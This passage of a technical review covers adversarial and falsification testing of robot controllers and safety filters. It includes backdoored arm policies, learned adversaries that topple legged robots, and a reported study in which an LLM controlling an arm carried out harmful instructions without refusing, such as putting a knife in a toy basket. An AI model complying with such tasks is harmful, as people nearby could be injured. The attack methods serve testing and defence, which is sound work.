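Zhang and colleagues also tried removing suspicious regions of the camera image before the policy received it. In five runs with the backdoor activated, the arm completed its proper task every time, although they also report that the planted behaviour occurred in one run. Retraining the policy on clean examples did not restore the proper task in any of five runs. On a small onboard computer, the image filtering reduced the arm's output from 32 to 29 task cycles in ten minutes. The filtering assumes that whatever activates the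 backdoor is in the background, not on the parts themselves.

Sometimes the instruction itself is harmful. Grover (2026), in *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting*, let the AI model GPT-6 Astra control a small robot arm through software that repeatedly prompted it for the next movement. The software limited speed and position but did not check whether the task was acceptable. Grover told the model to put vitamins in a children's snack bowl, chocolate on a cat's platter and a knife in a toy basket, giving each instruction five times.

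The model refused none of the 15 tasks and completed four, three with the vitamins and one with the chocolate. The other 11 attempts failed because the arm could not perform the movement. The model mentioned the possible harm in only 3 of its 464 responses during the trials. Nearly all the caution it expressed was about the arm's own motion, such as the risk of dragging the blade.

Grover then tested a check that prompts the same model, before the first movement, to answer whether it would carry out the instruction. Using the camera images from the start of each trial, the model answered no for all 15 harmful tasks and yes for all 15 harmless ones, such as putting the knife on a cutting board. With only 15 cases in each group, the true detection rate could be as low as about 80%, and the false-alarm rate as high as about 20%.

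The check ran on recorded images, not during live operation, so the result shows what it would have stopped. The instructions named the hazard plainly, and the model gave the same answers without the images. Grover did not test disguised instructions or hazards that appear partway through a task. The check and the controller use the same model, so the check is not independent. It also would not run if an intruder sent movement commands directly to the arm.

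## How do testers find the inputs that make a robot fail?

A learned policy usually has no proof of safety, and a filter's proof holds only under its assumptions. Engineers therefore also deliberately try to make robots fail, mostly in simulation, where a fall causes no damage. Falsification is an automated search for inputs that violate a stated safety requirement. The inputs can be commands, sensor errors, pushes or the movements of people nearby.

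The main difficulty is the number of possible inputs. A tester who can change a three-number command 50 times a second for ten seconds has 1,500 numbers to choose, and with a good controller nearly all combinations are harmless.

### Scoring a run

The requirement has to be one that a single run can break, such as "the robot never comes closer than half a metre to an obstacle." "The robot eventually reaches its goal" needs a deadline, because without one the robot might still arrive later, however long the run lasts.

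The tester then needs a score that shows how close each run came to breaking the requirement. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, call one common kind of score robustness. For the half-metre rule it is the smallest distance during the run minus 0.5 metres:

ρ = min over t of (d(t) − 0.5)

A positive score is the distance the robot had to spare, and a negative score means that it broke the rule.

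Suppose a robot drives towards a box and receives a stop command at a set distance from it. As in the earlier braking example, the robot reacts after a quarter of a second and brakes at 1.6 metres per second squared. The tester may choose any speed up to 1.2 metres per second and any distance from 1.2 to 3 metres. The search program receives only the score of each run and has no information about how the robot brakes.

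| Run | Speed (m/s) | Distance at stop command (m) | Smallest distance (m) | Score (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 1.85 | 1.35 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 1.60 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.45 | −0.05 |

The first four runs all pass, so the program could not rank them by pass or fail alone. The scores show that higher speeds and later stops both bring the robot closer to failure, and the fifth run breaks the rule. If the program drew both numbers at random, about one run in 1,700 would fail.

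A badly built score can misdirect the search. Suppose the requirement also limits a joint's torque to 40 newton-metres, and the program uses the smaller of the two margins as its score. A run with margins of 0.3 metres and 5 newton-metres scores 0.3, so the program keeps trying to shrink the distance margin even though the torque has reached 35 of the 40 newton-metres allowed. Corso and colleagues describe two remedies. The tester can divide each margin by the normal range of that quantity, if the range is known, or score the quantities separately and use an algorithm to choose which to pursue next.

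### Choosing the next input

The main methods differ in how they use the results of earlier runs.

| Method | How it chooses inputs | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | Draws them from a fixed distribution | How often the robot fails under that distribution | Very rare failures, at an affordable number of runs |
| Optimisation | Varies the inputs that scored worst so far | A concrete failure, often after far fewer runs | How likely that failure is, or that no other exists |
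| Adaptive stress testing | Learns which disturbances lead to failure and prefers probable ones | The most probable failure it could find | How easily somebody could cause a failure on purpose |
| Learned adversary | Trains a network that reacts to the robot at every step | How much harm one trained opponent does within set limits | That a better opponent would do no more |

Random testing is enough to find failures in a weak controller. Random command noise alone made the ordinary two-legged policy that Maslennikov and colleagues tested fail. For rarer failures, a tester can use importance sampling, which draws dangerous conditions more often than they occur and then corrects for the difference. If the tester picks wet floors ten times too often, each fall on a wet floor counts as a tenth of a fall.

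Otomo and colleagues used optimisation to search for harmful joint torques. Such a search can stop at an input that scores worse than all similar ones and miss the real failure, which a very different input would cause. Most optimisers also treat the input sequence as one long list of numbers and ignore the order of events, although an early push may matter only because it sets up a later one. Other methods build a tree of simulated situations, branching from those that look promising. These methods need a measure of how close two situations are, which is hard to define for a robot whose state mixes angles, speeds and foot contacts.

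None of this proves that a robot is safe. *Part-X* describes falsification methods as best-effort because they don't guarantee that failures are absent once the test budget runs out, which prevents their use in certification. Its own algorithm also estimates the probability that failing inputs exist and marks the regions where they may lie.

### The most probable failure

Some failures are of little use to a designer because no system could avoid them. An oncoming car can always swerve across the road at the last moment. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, therefore search for the most probable route to a failure. A reinforcement learning program chooses the disturbances and earns

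- a fixed bonus if the run ends in a failure,
- −d if it ends without one, where d is how far the run was from failing,
- log p(x) at every step before the end, where p(x) is the probability of the disturbance x.

Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities. If one rare gust with a probability of 1 in 1,000 topples a robot, the logarithm is −6.9. If three ordinary gusts in a row also topple it, each with a probability of 1 in 5, the combined probability is 1 in 125 and the logarithms add up to −4.8. The program ranks the three ordinary gusts higher, as would an engineer deciding what to fix first.

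Lee and colleagues applied the method to a prototype of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an approaching aircraft and tells them to climb or descend. They searched 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft, using 2,000 iterations for each, and varied how the pilots flew when no warning was active. In 18 encounters the search found a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Several happened because the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded, so one began its climb from below the other. Few of the near collisions had a single cause. For the remaining 82 encounters, the team could not tell whether a near collision was impossible or the search had missed one.

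The search controlled only the seeds of the simulator's random number generator, without using the internals of the collision-avoidance software. It could return to any earlier moment by replaying the same seeds. A second version of the method runs two systems side by side and searches for failures that occur in only one of them. This version would suit an integrator whose supplier has just replaced a robot's policy.

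The original program explored a tree of possible runs. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) used deep reinforcement learning instead and found failures that were more likely to occur, with less computation. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes the method for ships.

The probability term, however, makes the search less suitable for security testing. A human operator would almost never reverse a joystick 20 times in four seconds at exactly the wrong points in the stride, so the search would avoid that sequence, but an intruder's program could easily send it. A tester looking for hostile inputs needs to limit the search by what an intruder can do rather than by how likely each input is.

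### The ETH Zurich study

In the ETH Zurich study *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained adversaries this way against two controllers for the four-legged robot ANYmal. The simpler controller senses only the robot's own body. The stronger one also scans the ground and keeps a short history of the robot's movement. It had been used in a winning entry to the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a US competition for robots in tunnels and caves.

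The adversary could attack the stronger controller through up to three channels. It received the same observations as the policy and acted 50 times a second.

| Channel | Limits | Largest change per step |
|---|---|---|
| Command | ±0.5 m/s forwards and sideways, ±0.5 rad/s turning | 0.05 m/s or 0.05 rad/s |
| Observation | Error of ±3° in the sensed roll, pitch and yaw | 0.3° |
| Force on the feet | ±15 N | 1.5 N |

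The team chose these limits from experience with robots in the field, because testers would learn little from a push of 10,000 newtons, which would topple any robot. The commands are mild enough that Nav2's smoother, at its default limits, would pass their forward and turning parts unchanged.

The adversary learned to maximise

E[ Σ γ^t (−alive + r_aux) ] − λ · (product of the layers' weight norms)

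where "alive" is 1 for as long as the robot has not failed, so the adversary loses a point at every step until it succeeds. The extra reward r_aux is

c₁ g_z + c₂ (ω_x² + ω_y²) + c₃ Σ max(0, |τ_j| / τ_limit,j − 1)

The first part grows as the body tips over, the second as it rocks faster, and the third as the joint torques exceed their limits. The three parts reward the adversary for progress before it has ever caused a fall.

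The last term of the main formula keeps the attack smooth by penalising an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the adversary's network. Without it, the adversary flipped between its largest positive and negative values, which real sensor errors do not do. The penalty makes the test more realistic for natural faults, but it probably makes the test too weak for command attacks, because an intruder has no reason to keep the commands smooth.

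With the full reward, training settled on a successful attack after 240 iterations. It took 650 without the tilting and rocking terms and 720 without the torque term. An adversary trained on the more obvious reward, the negative of the policy's own, never made the robot fall. A fall ends the run and stops further penalties to the policy, so this adversary gains more by making the robot walk badly for a long time.

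### Pushes, volunteers and the adversary

Shi and colleagues first compared the learned adversary with four standard push tests, using the simpler controller in simulation. The robot walked forward on flat ground at 0.4 metres per second, and every method could push its body with up to 100 newtons along each axis. The standard tests applied a constant random force, a random force that changed every two seconds, the maximum force in a direction that changed every two seconds, or a random shove lasting 0.2 seconds. None caused a failure in 1,000 trials, whereas the learned adversary made the robot fall every time.

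The team also invited 100 volunteers with a background in robotics to do the same with a joystick. They could push the robot and override its sideways and turning commands. Each had five minutes to try after learning the controls. Three succeeded, and the robot stayed up for an average of 4.0, 5.8 and 11.5 seconds in their successful attacks, compared with 1.38 seconds against a learned adversary.

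To make the contest fairer, the team hid the joint readings from that adversary and let it change its inputs only five times a second. It had still practiced far more than the volunteers, training on many simulated runs while they had five minutes. A determined person with a copy of the simulator would have more time, so the result is better evidence about informal testing by hand than about human attackers.

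### Combining the channels

The stronger controller was harder to defeat. Within the limits in the table, adversaries that used only the command, only the observation or only the forces all failed. Adversaries that used any two of these channels, or all three, succeeded.

The search found no sequence of small, smooth commands that made the stronger controller fail, which is mildly reassuring for a robot that exposes only its command topic. But the team did not try larger or more abrupt commands on that controller, and an unprotected topic would accept those too. On stairs, the adversary also used the surroundings by turning the robot towards the edge before making it fall.

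The team could not reproduce the simulated forces on the feet, so it tested the real robot with commands and orientation errors. With errors of up to 3 degrees, the robot lost its balance, as it had in simulation, and an early stop prevented damage. With errors scaled down to 2 degrees, it stayed upright both in simulation and in the real test.

Those two numbers are uncomfortably close. When the team compared the robot's orientation estimate with a motion-capture system on a flat indoor floor, the peak errors reached almost 3 degrees, and errors tend to be larger on rough or slippery ground. Unlike the adversary's errors, these natural ones are not timed to the worst moment of each stride. Still, someone who controls the commands and can read the robot's sensor topics might be able to wait for a large error instead of creating one.

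### Retraining and attacking again

Shi and colleagues then retrained the stronger controller in simulation, using the adversary in place of ordinary random disturbances with a probability of 5%. They kept this probability low because a controller that falls too often in training can become overcautious. After retraining, the controller's average speed error had changed by no more than 0.008 metres per second on any of four types of terrain.

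A new adversary, trained against the improved controller, could not make the robot fall. The team raised the limit on the orientation error to 5 degrees, and the attack still failed in simulation and on the real robot, even when the operator added pushes by hand.

An experiment with the simpler controller shows why one failed attack is not enough to establish that a controller is robust. The team limited the first adversary to sideways pushes in one direction, and it made the robot fall. They retrained the policy against this adversary, then let a second one push from both sides. The second adversary also made the robot fall, mostly by pushing from the side that the first could not use. Retraining had fixed only the weakness that the first adversary found.

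The failed attack on the stronger controller could have a similar gap, because it left out the 208 ground-height measurements that this controller also receives. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not guaranteed to find every weakness. The same method also defeated a controller that plans the steps of the four-legged Unitree A1 from equations rather than with a neural network.

### What a thousand clean runs prove

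If a robot fails with probability p in each run, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

By the statistical rule of three, a tester who sees no failures in 1,000 runs can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. To show that it is below 1 in 10,000, the tester needs 30,000 runs without a failure. Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that seeing no side effects does not show that a treatment causes none.

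The bound assumes the runs are independent. A thousand runs that repeat the same ten pushes from the same starting pose provide only about as much evidence as ten runs. The bound also assumes the robot's inputs in use will be drawn the same way as those in the test. In *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025), one learned policy closed a bin in 93% of runs under the original conditions, but only 7% when the testers deliberately disturbed the task.

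An adversary breaks the second assumption. A robot might fall only after one particular sequence of ten commands, with five options for each command. There are 5¹⁰, or almost ten million, such sequences, so random testing would need about that many runs on average to find the right one. After 1,000 clean runs, the rule of three would correctly put the failure rate under random commands below 0.3%, but an intruder who knows the sequence could make the robot fall every time.

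The push tests at ETH Zurich are an example of this. If the 1,000 trials were independent, they bound the failure rate under random pushes at 0.3%, yet the same controller failed in every run against an adversary with the same force limit. With one failure in 1,700 random runs, even the braking example would have a 56% chance of passing a 1,000-run random test, while the guided search needed five runs to find a failure.

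Applying the rule to attackers would also be a mistake. If 30 trained adversaries all fail, a tester cannot conclude that the next one has less than a 10% chance of success, because it may use a better method. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that learned attacks are sensitive to their training settings and that a tester must retrain them for each policy. It evaluates policies against three families of attack and takes the worst result, and it notes that earlier studies used far fewer adversaries, such as 30, 50 or 216. An assessor who reads that a robot "resisted adversarial testing" should ask how many adversaries the tester trained, with what limits, and whether anyone tuned them to that robot.

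### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies extend the method to more kinds of robots and failures. They use different robots, limits and measures, so their figures do not show whether walking controllers in general have become harder to defeat.

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, trained an adversary against policies for the Unitree G1. It can alter both the observations and the actions, but it pays a price λ for each step at which it interferes:

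maximise E[ Σ R_attack ] − λ Σ b_t

where b_t is 1 if it attacks at step t and 0 if it doesn't. It therefore learns to wait for the moments when the humanoid is most vulnerable. Zhang and colleagues argue that a constant attack is worse for training, because the policy notices it and becomes cautious instead of fixing the weakness. They alternate between training the adversary and the policy, and report that the real G1 then crossed difficult terrain and followed agile movements more reliably. Those trials show how the robot copes with natural difficulties more than how it would fare against a new attacker.

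Experiments on humanoids also support the finding that combined disturbances are the dangerous ones. *SafeFall* identified six main causes of falls in hardware experiments and found that they rarely act alone. A typical fall might involve a drifting sensor together with a push, or a slipping foot during a control delay. *SafeFall* therefore combined one to three causes in each of its 81,920 simulated runs. Tests that vary one factor at a time would miss many falls with combined causes.

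Researchers have not settled on one reward for the adversary. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks* (2025) uses the negative of the policy's reward on a simulated four-legged robot. The same form of reward produced no falls in work at ETH Zurich. Such an attack can still expose poor performance, but a safety assessment needs a fall rate, which a drop in reward does not measure.

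A single adversary tends to find one weakness and exploit it repeatedly. *Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm* (2025) instead builds a collection of simulated terrains on which two-legged and four-legged robots fail in different ways, and uses the terrains to improve the robots' controllers. *ROBOGATE* (2026) concentrates its tests near the boundary between success and failure, and maps that boundary across conditions such as friction and mass. This map may be more useful to an integrator than the single worst case, because it shows which operating conditions to rule out.

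Other researchers guide the search with diffusion models, networks that generate new examples resembling their training data. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compared a diffusion model with an older optimisation method, using failures from ordinary random simulation as the reference. In one traffic scenario, the diffusion model scored 0.43 for coverage of the reference failures and the older method scored 0.24, partly because the older method produced too many improbable crashes. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) steers a diffusion model towards failures and treats the result as importance sampling. It proves that steering helps if and only if the score used to guide it is higher for failures than for safe runs, so steering with a badly designed score may not help.

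The requirement has become broader for robot arms that follow written instructions. In *RedVLA* (2026), an arm told to open the middle drawer pressed against an already open lower drawer. The arm hardly moved, but the contact force exceeded 100 newtons. In another run, an arm switched on a stove and put a book on the burner. Both runs would have counted as safe under a score based only on speed or on distance from a person.

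Testers can also replace the physics simulator with a model that generates video of what the robot would do. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), a team edited hazards into images of a workspace and used Google's video model Veo to predict the outcome. In the generated videos, the robot touched a person's hand when told to quickly grab a red block, and closed a laptop with scissors still inside when told to close it. The team recreated the scenes with real props and saw the same unsafe behaviour. This is an easy way to find candidates for a hardware test, though testers can miss hazards that the video model depicts incorrectly.

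*StressDream* (2026) steers such predictions towards bad outcomes. It also predicted failure for some runs that had succeeded. Many of these runs looked risky on inspection, so a few may have succeeded only by luck. A tester cannot tell from the recordings alone which runs were lucky and which predictions were false alarms.

*Taming VLAs under Robot Execution Errors* (2026) tests what happens when an arm does not carry out its policy's actions exactly, a problem closer to an action attack. It provides a set of simulated execution errors called RoboStress and a method that lets the policy compensate for them while it runs. The paper states that its improvements in task success are not safety guarantees and that use around people requires further evaluation and safeguards.

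## How is the safety layer itself tested?

A well-trained policy rarely triggers its safety filter. If the policy proposes one unsafe action in 10,000 and acts 50 times a second, the filter has to intervene about 18 times an hour, probably in much the same way each time. A tester therefore replaces the policy with a program that sends the worst actions it can, and checks what reaches the motors. For many filters, the result stays valid when the integrator installs a new policy. But the filters in *Agile But Safe* and *Shield-Loco* must be retested with each new policy because they predict the behaviour of one particular policy.

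DAM (2026), the design document of an early open-source safety layer called Detachable Action Monitor, describes a simple test rig. A mock policy returns actions from a fixed list, mock sensors replay recorded readings, and a mock motor interface records every action that gets through. The tester then compares the inputs with the recorded actions.

The recording has to be made at the receiving end. ROS 2's standard recorder gets its own copy of each message, so a poor network can lose one copy and deliver the other. When *ros2probe* (2026) deliberately dropped 10% of messages, the recorder missed only 9% of the messages that the receiving program missed, about what would be expected if the two losses were independent. A log from that recorder could therefore show a command that never reached the filter, or omit one that did.

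### A test plan

The plan below starts with single bad values and ends with several faults at once. Each "in time" in the plan needs a specific time limit from the robot's risk assessment, such as half a second.

| Test | What the tester does | The layer passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary values | Sends values just inside, exactly on and just outside each limit | Permitted values pass unchanged, and the layer reduces or rejects the others |
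| Malformed and non-finite values | Sends wrong lengths and data types, NaN, infinity and future timestamps | Nothing from the message reaches the motors, and the next valid message works normally |
| Sudden jumps | Sends full reversals, at the normal message rate and at ten times that rate | The output never changes faster than its limit per second |
| Lost or late messages | Drops, delays, repeats and reorders commands and sensor readings | The robot reaches a safe state in time and does not carry out old commands when they arrive |
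| Crashed filter | Kills or freezes the filter while the robot is moving fast | No unchecked action reaches the motors, the robot reaches a safe state in time, and the emergency stop still works |
| Contradictory constraints | Creates a situation in which no action meets every rule | The layer sends its documented fallback and logs the conflict |
| Combined faults | Applies two or three of the faults above together | The layer meets the criteria for each of them |

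Every test needs some harmless commands as well. A layer that blocked everything would pass any test that only checked for unsafe actions.

A barrier filter's boundary changes as the robot moves. In the earlier example with one obstacle, the speed limit is 1 metre per second at a distance of 1.5 metres and 0.2 metres per second at 0.7 metres, so the tester has to repeat the boundary tests at several distances. A learned filter has no written limit. In *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters*, Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a network to imitate a barrier filter using only camera images, the robot's speed and the proposed action. To find the network's boundary, they held the scene fixed, varied the proposed acceleration and turning rate, and marked where the network began to change them. The boundary closely matched the original filter's, though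 they show only two moments from one simulated run.

Tests with non-finite or extreme values can reveal gaps in a check that correctly rejects missing or outdated inputs. *AgriSense* (2026) tested a readiness check for a greenhouse robot's learned model. The check rejected all 52 sets of inputs that were missing, too old or out of step with each other, but accepted all 64 with non-finite or extreme values because it covered only presence and timing. In simulation, a separate command guard brought the robot to a safe standstill within 0.864 seconds after each of 90 injected faults. In nine more tests, faults occurred during plant treatment, and the robot stopped without giving another dose. It was already nearly at rest, so these nine tests do not measure emergency braking from travelling speed.

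Testers usually drop or delay messages by putting a small program between the sender and the receiver. The one in *ROS Help Desk* (2025) intercepts a sensor topic and corrupts, drops or delays messages at a chosen frequency, and a separate script kills whole programs. *Fast and Realistic Automated Scenario Simulations and Reporting* (2025) describes a similar tool for a racing car's software that can also repeat an old value, add an offset or noise, or multiply a value by a constant. Applying that multiplier to an action topic would reproduce the amplification attack described earlier.

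The tester also has to confirm that each fault occurred, or they might credit the robot with surviving a fault that never happened. *EAST* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) injected faults into simulated two-armed robots and recorded evidence of each one, such as the altered command or the time of an event. The plan covered all 74 possible combinations of task, policy and fault type, but only 63 produced valid evidence. *EAST* tests policies, but the same check is just as useful for a safety layer.

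A robot should fail closed when its filter crashes, but it may still need to act in an emergency. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) therefore keeps a few emergency actions under a separate policy, including stopping, releasing a dangerous force and returning to a marked safe position. The tester should try each of these actions with the main filter switched off.

*Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2026) distinguishes three results when constraints may conflict. The program has verified that a safe action exists, has verified that none exists, or cannot tell because of rounding errors. A test should include all three, and the layer should never treat an unresolved case as safe. The fallback also needs a test because it may not prevent a collision. For example, the fallback in *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments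 Under Acceleration Limits* (2026) respects the drone's acceleration limits but does not guarantee that the drone will avoid the obstacle.

The six kinds of fault make 15 pairs and 20 groups of three, which is few enough to test in simulation. Combinations need testing because faults can make each other worse. For example, the error from an outdated distance reading grows with the robot's speed, so testing outdated readings at low speed shows little about their effect during a hostile command.

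### An operator who tries to hit things

A person can also test the filter by trying to defeat it, adjusting each attempt based on how the robot reacts. Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) tested a filter for robot arms this way in *X-Safe*.

X-Safe samples 1,024 sets of joint angles close to the current one and uses a simulator to check which of them would cause a collision. It cuts the parts with collisions out of the region and samples again, up to 12 times, until a statistical test indicates that at most 2% of what remains would collide. It then scales the proposed movement a:

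a_safe = a × (distance to the edge of the safe region) / (largest permitted step)

If a joint may move up to 0.015 radians per step in the direction of a, and the safe region ends after 0.006 radians in that direction, the filter multiplies the movement by 0.4. A request for 0.010 radians becomes 0.004, and a request for 0.005 becomes 0.002 even though 0.005 was already safe. The arm therefore slows down as it approaches an obstacle. If no region passes the test within 12 rounds, a fallback moves the arm towards the centre of the last region tried.

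In a demonstration by Beaudin and colleagues, an operator used a hand controller to steer a real UFactory xArm7 towards objects on a crowded table, and later towards an obstacle that appeared in the arm's direct path. The fallback consistently moved the arm away. The paper does not report how many attempts the operator made, so a failure rate cannot be calculated.

One reported test placed an obstacle in the usual path of an arm controlled by a learned policy. Without the filter, the arm hit the obstacle in all 25 runs. With the filter, it hit nothing in 25 runs, though by the rule of three the 95% upper bound on the collision rate is still about 12%. Task success fell from 52% to 44%. The remaining failures came from a loop in which the policy moved the arm towards the obstacle and the fallback moved it away again.

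In simulation, a different arm completed its task in 66% of runs with X-Safe's own fallback. Replacing that fallback with a plain stop lowered success to 44% because the arm got stuck near obstacles.

Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching*, counted the attempts. An operator used a virtual-reality headset to control the arm of a Unitree G1 in front of two wall switches, neither of them live. The filter kept the tool at least 5 centimetres from the switch that the operator had not selected. If the operator kept pushing against that limit, the arm returned to its starting position and waited for permission to resume.

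In each of 12 rounds, the operator first tried to use the selected switch and then deliberately pushed the tool towards the other one. The tool never touched the wrong switch, and the arm returned automatically in 11 rounds. In the remaining round, the tool moved past the edge of the box that represented the switch in the filter's model, and the geometry calculation stopped working. The filter froze the arm, which was the safe response, but it had no way to recover. The arm stayed frozen for 61 seconds until the operator requested a return. Recording only contacts would have missed this failure and counted the round as a complete success.

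Several other details of this test are useful to anyone planning one:

- The commanded position never came closer than 50.00 millimetres to the forbidden switch, but the arm lagged behind its commands and its measured position reached 49.04. A log of commands alone would have missed this. Both distances come from the filter's camera-based model, so the test does not show how far the tool was from the real switch.
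- The solver took about 0.5 milliseconds on average, but the full control loop overran its 20 milliseconds 461 times and once took 36.8.
- At one candidate standing position, the arm's starting pose was only 4.92 centimetres from the forbidden switch, inside the 5-centimetre limit, so returning there produced no visible retreat. The team added a check that the return position is at least 10 centimetres away.

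Yoo and colleagues used a hostile command that never gave up. They replaced the policy of a wheeled robot with an instruction to drive straight ahead at 0.75 metres per second regardless of what was in the way. With v as the current speed, the requested acceleration was

a = (0.75 − v) / 0.1

so the more the filter slowed the robot, the harder the command pushed. At a standstill it requested 7.5 metres per second squared. In a library, the filter stopped the robot for a person who was crossing and steered it round a fixed obstacle. In a lobby, it turned the robot away from a wall and waited for another person to pass.

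This result is encouraging for a filter that has only a camera image and the robot's speed, but Yoo and colleagues show only a few selected cases and give no success rate. Their main hardware trials used three ordinary navigation policies in three places. Collisions occurred in 51 of 90 runs without the filter and 19 of 90 with it. Since the filter still allowed a collision in about a fifth of ordinary runs, it would probably not prevent every collision under a persistent hostile command.

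### When the space gets crowded

*Adversarial Stress Testing of SPARK Humanoid Safety Filters* (Ghosh, Sow and Zhang, 2026) compared several filters on the same task from SPARK, a set of simulated tests for humanoid safety. In this task, a Unitree G1 reaches for goals among stationary obstacles. The table gives the number of time steps in which some part of the robot overlapped an obstacle.

| Filter | How it works | 5 obstacles | 15 obstacles | 30 obstacles |
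|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control barrier function | Limits how fast the safety margin may shrink | 0 | 35 | 106 |
| Potential field | Pushes the robot away from obstacles | 0 | 258 | 646 |
| Sliding mode | Corrects the action when the robot reaches the edge of the safe set | 0 | 168 | 96 |
| Sublevel safe set | Combines features of the barrier and safe set methods | 0 | 164 | 136 |
| Safe set algorithm | Uses a safety index to keep the robot in a safe set | 166 | 314 | 294 |

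With 5 obstacles, four of the filters looked equally good. With 15 obstacles, the barrier filter was clearly the safest, and with 30, the sliding-mode filter had the fewest collision steps. An integrator who tested only in the easiest setting would have had no reason to avoid the potential-field filter, which did by far the worst in the most crowded one.

The exact ranking of the filters is less reliable. Three of them had fewer collision steps with 30 obstacles than with 15, so the placement of the obstacles may have mattered as much as their number. The difference between 96 and 106 is too small to show that one filter is better. Counting time steps also does not distinguish one long contact from many short ones.

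The team also falsified the distances just before each filter used them, leaving the simulated world unchanged, which tested the filter separately from the sensors. They added random noise in some runs and delayed the readings by up to 10 time steps in others. Noise quickly made the potential-field filter worse, while the barrier and sublevel filters stayed fairly stable. But the potential-field filter had the fewest collision steps when readings were delayed, so a filter's resistance to noise was a poor predictor of its resistance to delay.

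These results all come from one SPARK task. Some runs took several hours, so the team could repeat the tests with only a few random starting points. The filters also repeatedly reported finding no solution, but the team did not count how often. Some of the collisions may therefore have come from how the software handled conflicting constraints rather than from weaknesses in the filtering method, and the team cannot tell the two apart from these results.

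### Fuzzing and hardware in the loop

A fixed test plan includes only the faults its author thought of. Fuzzing generates large numbers of unusual or malformed inputs and checks for crashes, hangs and other bad reactions. Unlike falsification, it can start without a stated requirement.

The survey *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (2026) describes several fuzzers for robots. RoboFuzz and ROZZ vary several inputs and their timing, and can find software crashes and unsafe physical behaviour. RVFuzzer changes the control parameters of robotic vehicles and uses unstable motion as a sign that it is nearing a fault. It has found settings that the software accepted but that made the vehicle unsafe, much like the harmful gain changes described earlier. Other researchers used RoboFuzz to inject believable but false distance readings, which a simple range check would accept.

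Testing in a simulator can hide the effects of a slow filter. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) tested filters with a limit of 50 milliseconds per action. The fastest version took about 43 milliseconds. Another took more than four times the limit, but this did not affect its task results because the simulator paused while the filter ran. A real robot would keep moving during that delay.

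In hardware-in-the-loop testing, the real onboard computer runs the software while a simulator supplies the sensor readings and responds to the commands. *FaultGene* (2026) tests self-driving software this way by delaying or dropping sensor data, shifting the apparent position of the sensors, and flipping individual bits in the computer's calculations. Bit flips are worth including in tests of a safety filter because they can corrupt a correct limit after the program has loaded it.

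The survey of attacks on embodied agents by Liu and colleagues recommends starting in simulation, then adding realistic sensor effects, and only then testing the real robot. For dangerous tests, it recommends a safety cage, low speed and force, soft targets and an independent emergency stop. This stop should not depend on the filter under test.

### Repeating the tests after every change

A regression suite is a set of tests that runs again whenever the software changes. DAM's *Adversarial Testing* builds one around an attacker who controls the policy's output and can influence the sensor readings.

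| Threat | Result the suite requires |
|---|---|
| NaN or infinity in a joint angle, tool position or speed | The layer treats it as a violation |
| A value that exceeds a limit by the smallest possible amount | The layer blocks it |
| A safety check that crashes or takes too long | The layer rejects the action |
| One strict check among many permissive ones | The strictest decision wins |

Work on the NaN threat revealed a serious fault in five of DAM's checks, including those for joint limits and forbidden zones. They approved actions when their inputs contained NaN. The developer fixed the checks, and any change that reintroduces the fault now fails the test suite and cannot be merged into the main code. DAM also has modes that log unsafe actions without blocking them, so an integrator should run the suite with the settings the robot will use in operation.

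The project is still at an early stage. Its test suite contains at least one attack for each threat, so a pass shows only that the layer blocks those attacks. The developer has postponed random fuzzing.

Repeating a fixed set of tests adds less evidence than running the same number of new ones. *APEXA* (2026) tested a gate for motor commands in a laboratory instrument with 50 scenarios, including out-of-range positions, contradictory commands and very large movements. Four AI models each went through the scenarios, and the gate failed in none of the 200 tests. But the gate follows fixed rules and gives the same answer to the same command, so the results are closer to 50 separate tests than to 200. The tests also used a simulated motor controller.

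Unlike a regression suite, which belongs to one product, a conformance test checks whether any product meets a common specification. In *Proposal*, a thread on the ROS forum, a developer suggests a conformance test for devices that sit between a robot's computer and its motors. A machine-readable contract would state the limits on speed, acceleration and force, and what happens when the device stops the robot. A test program would send the device malformed and random messages, check whether it hangs, and produce a log that others can verify. The developer has published a draft specification and a sample log, but the thread contains no test results.

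One reply in the thread, perhaps its most useful part, lists what would make such a test credible. The test should look for an unsupervised route to the motors as well as trying the supervised one. It should also check how each component behaves when it fails, and whether a limit that holds at 10 commands a second still holds at 200. The reply adds that a suite which still passes after somebody kills the supervising program "is measuring nothing". This can easily happen on a robot that fails closed, because it then blocks every command, including the unsafe ones. The harmless commands in the test plan would reveal the problem, since they would be blocked too.

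### What to report

No single figure describes a safety layer well. Suppose a tester sends 1,000 actions, 100 of them unsafe, to two filters.

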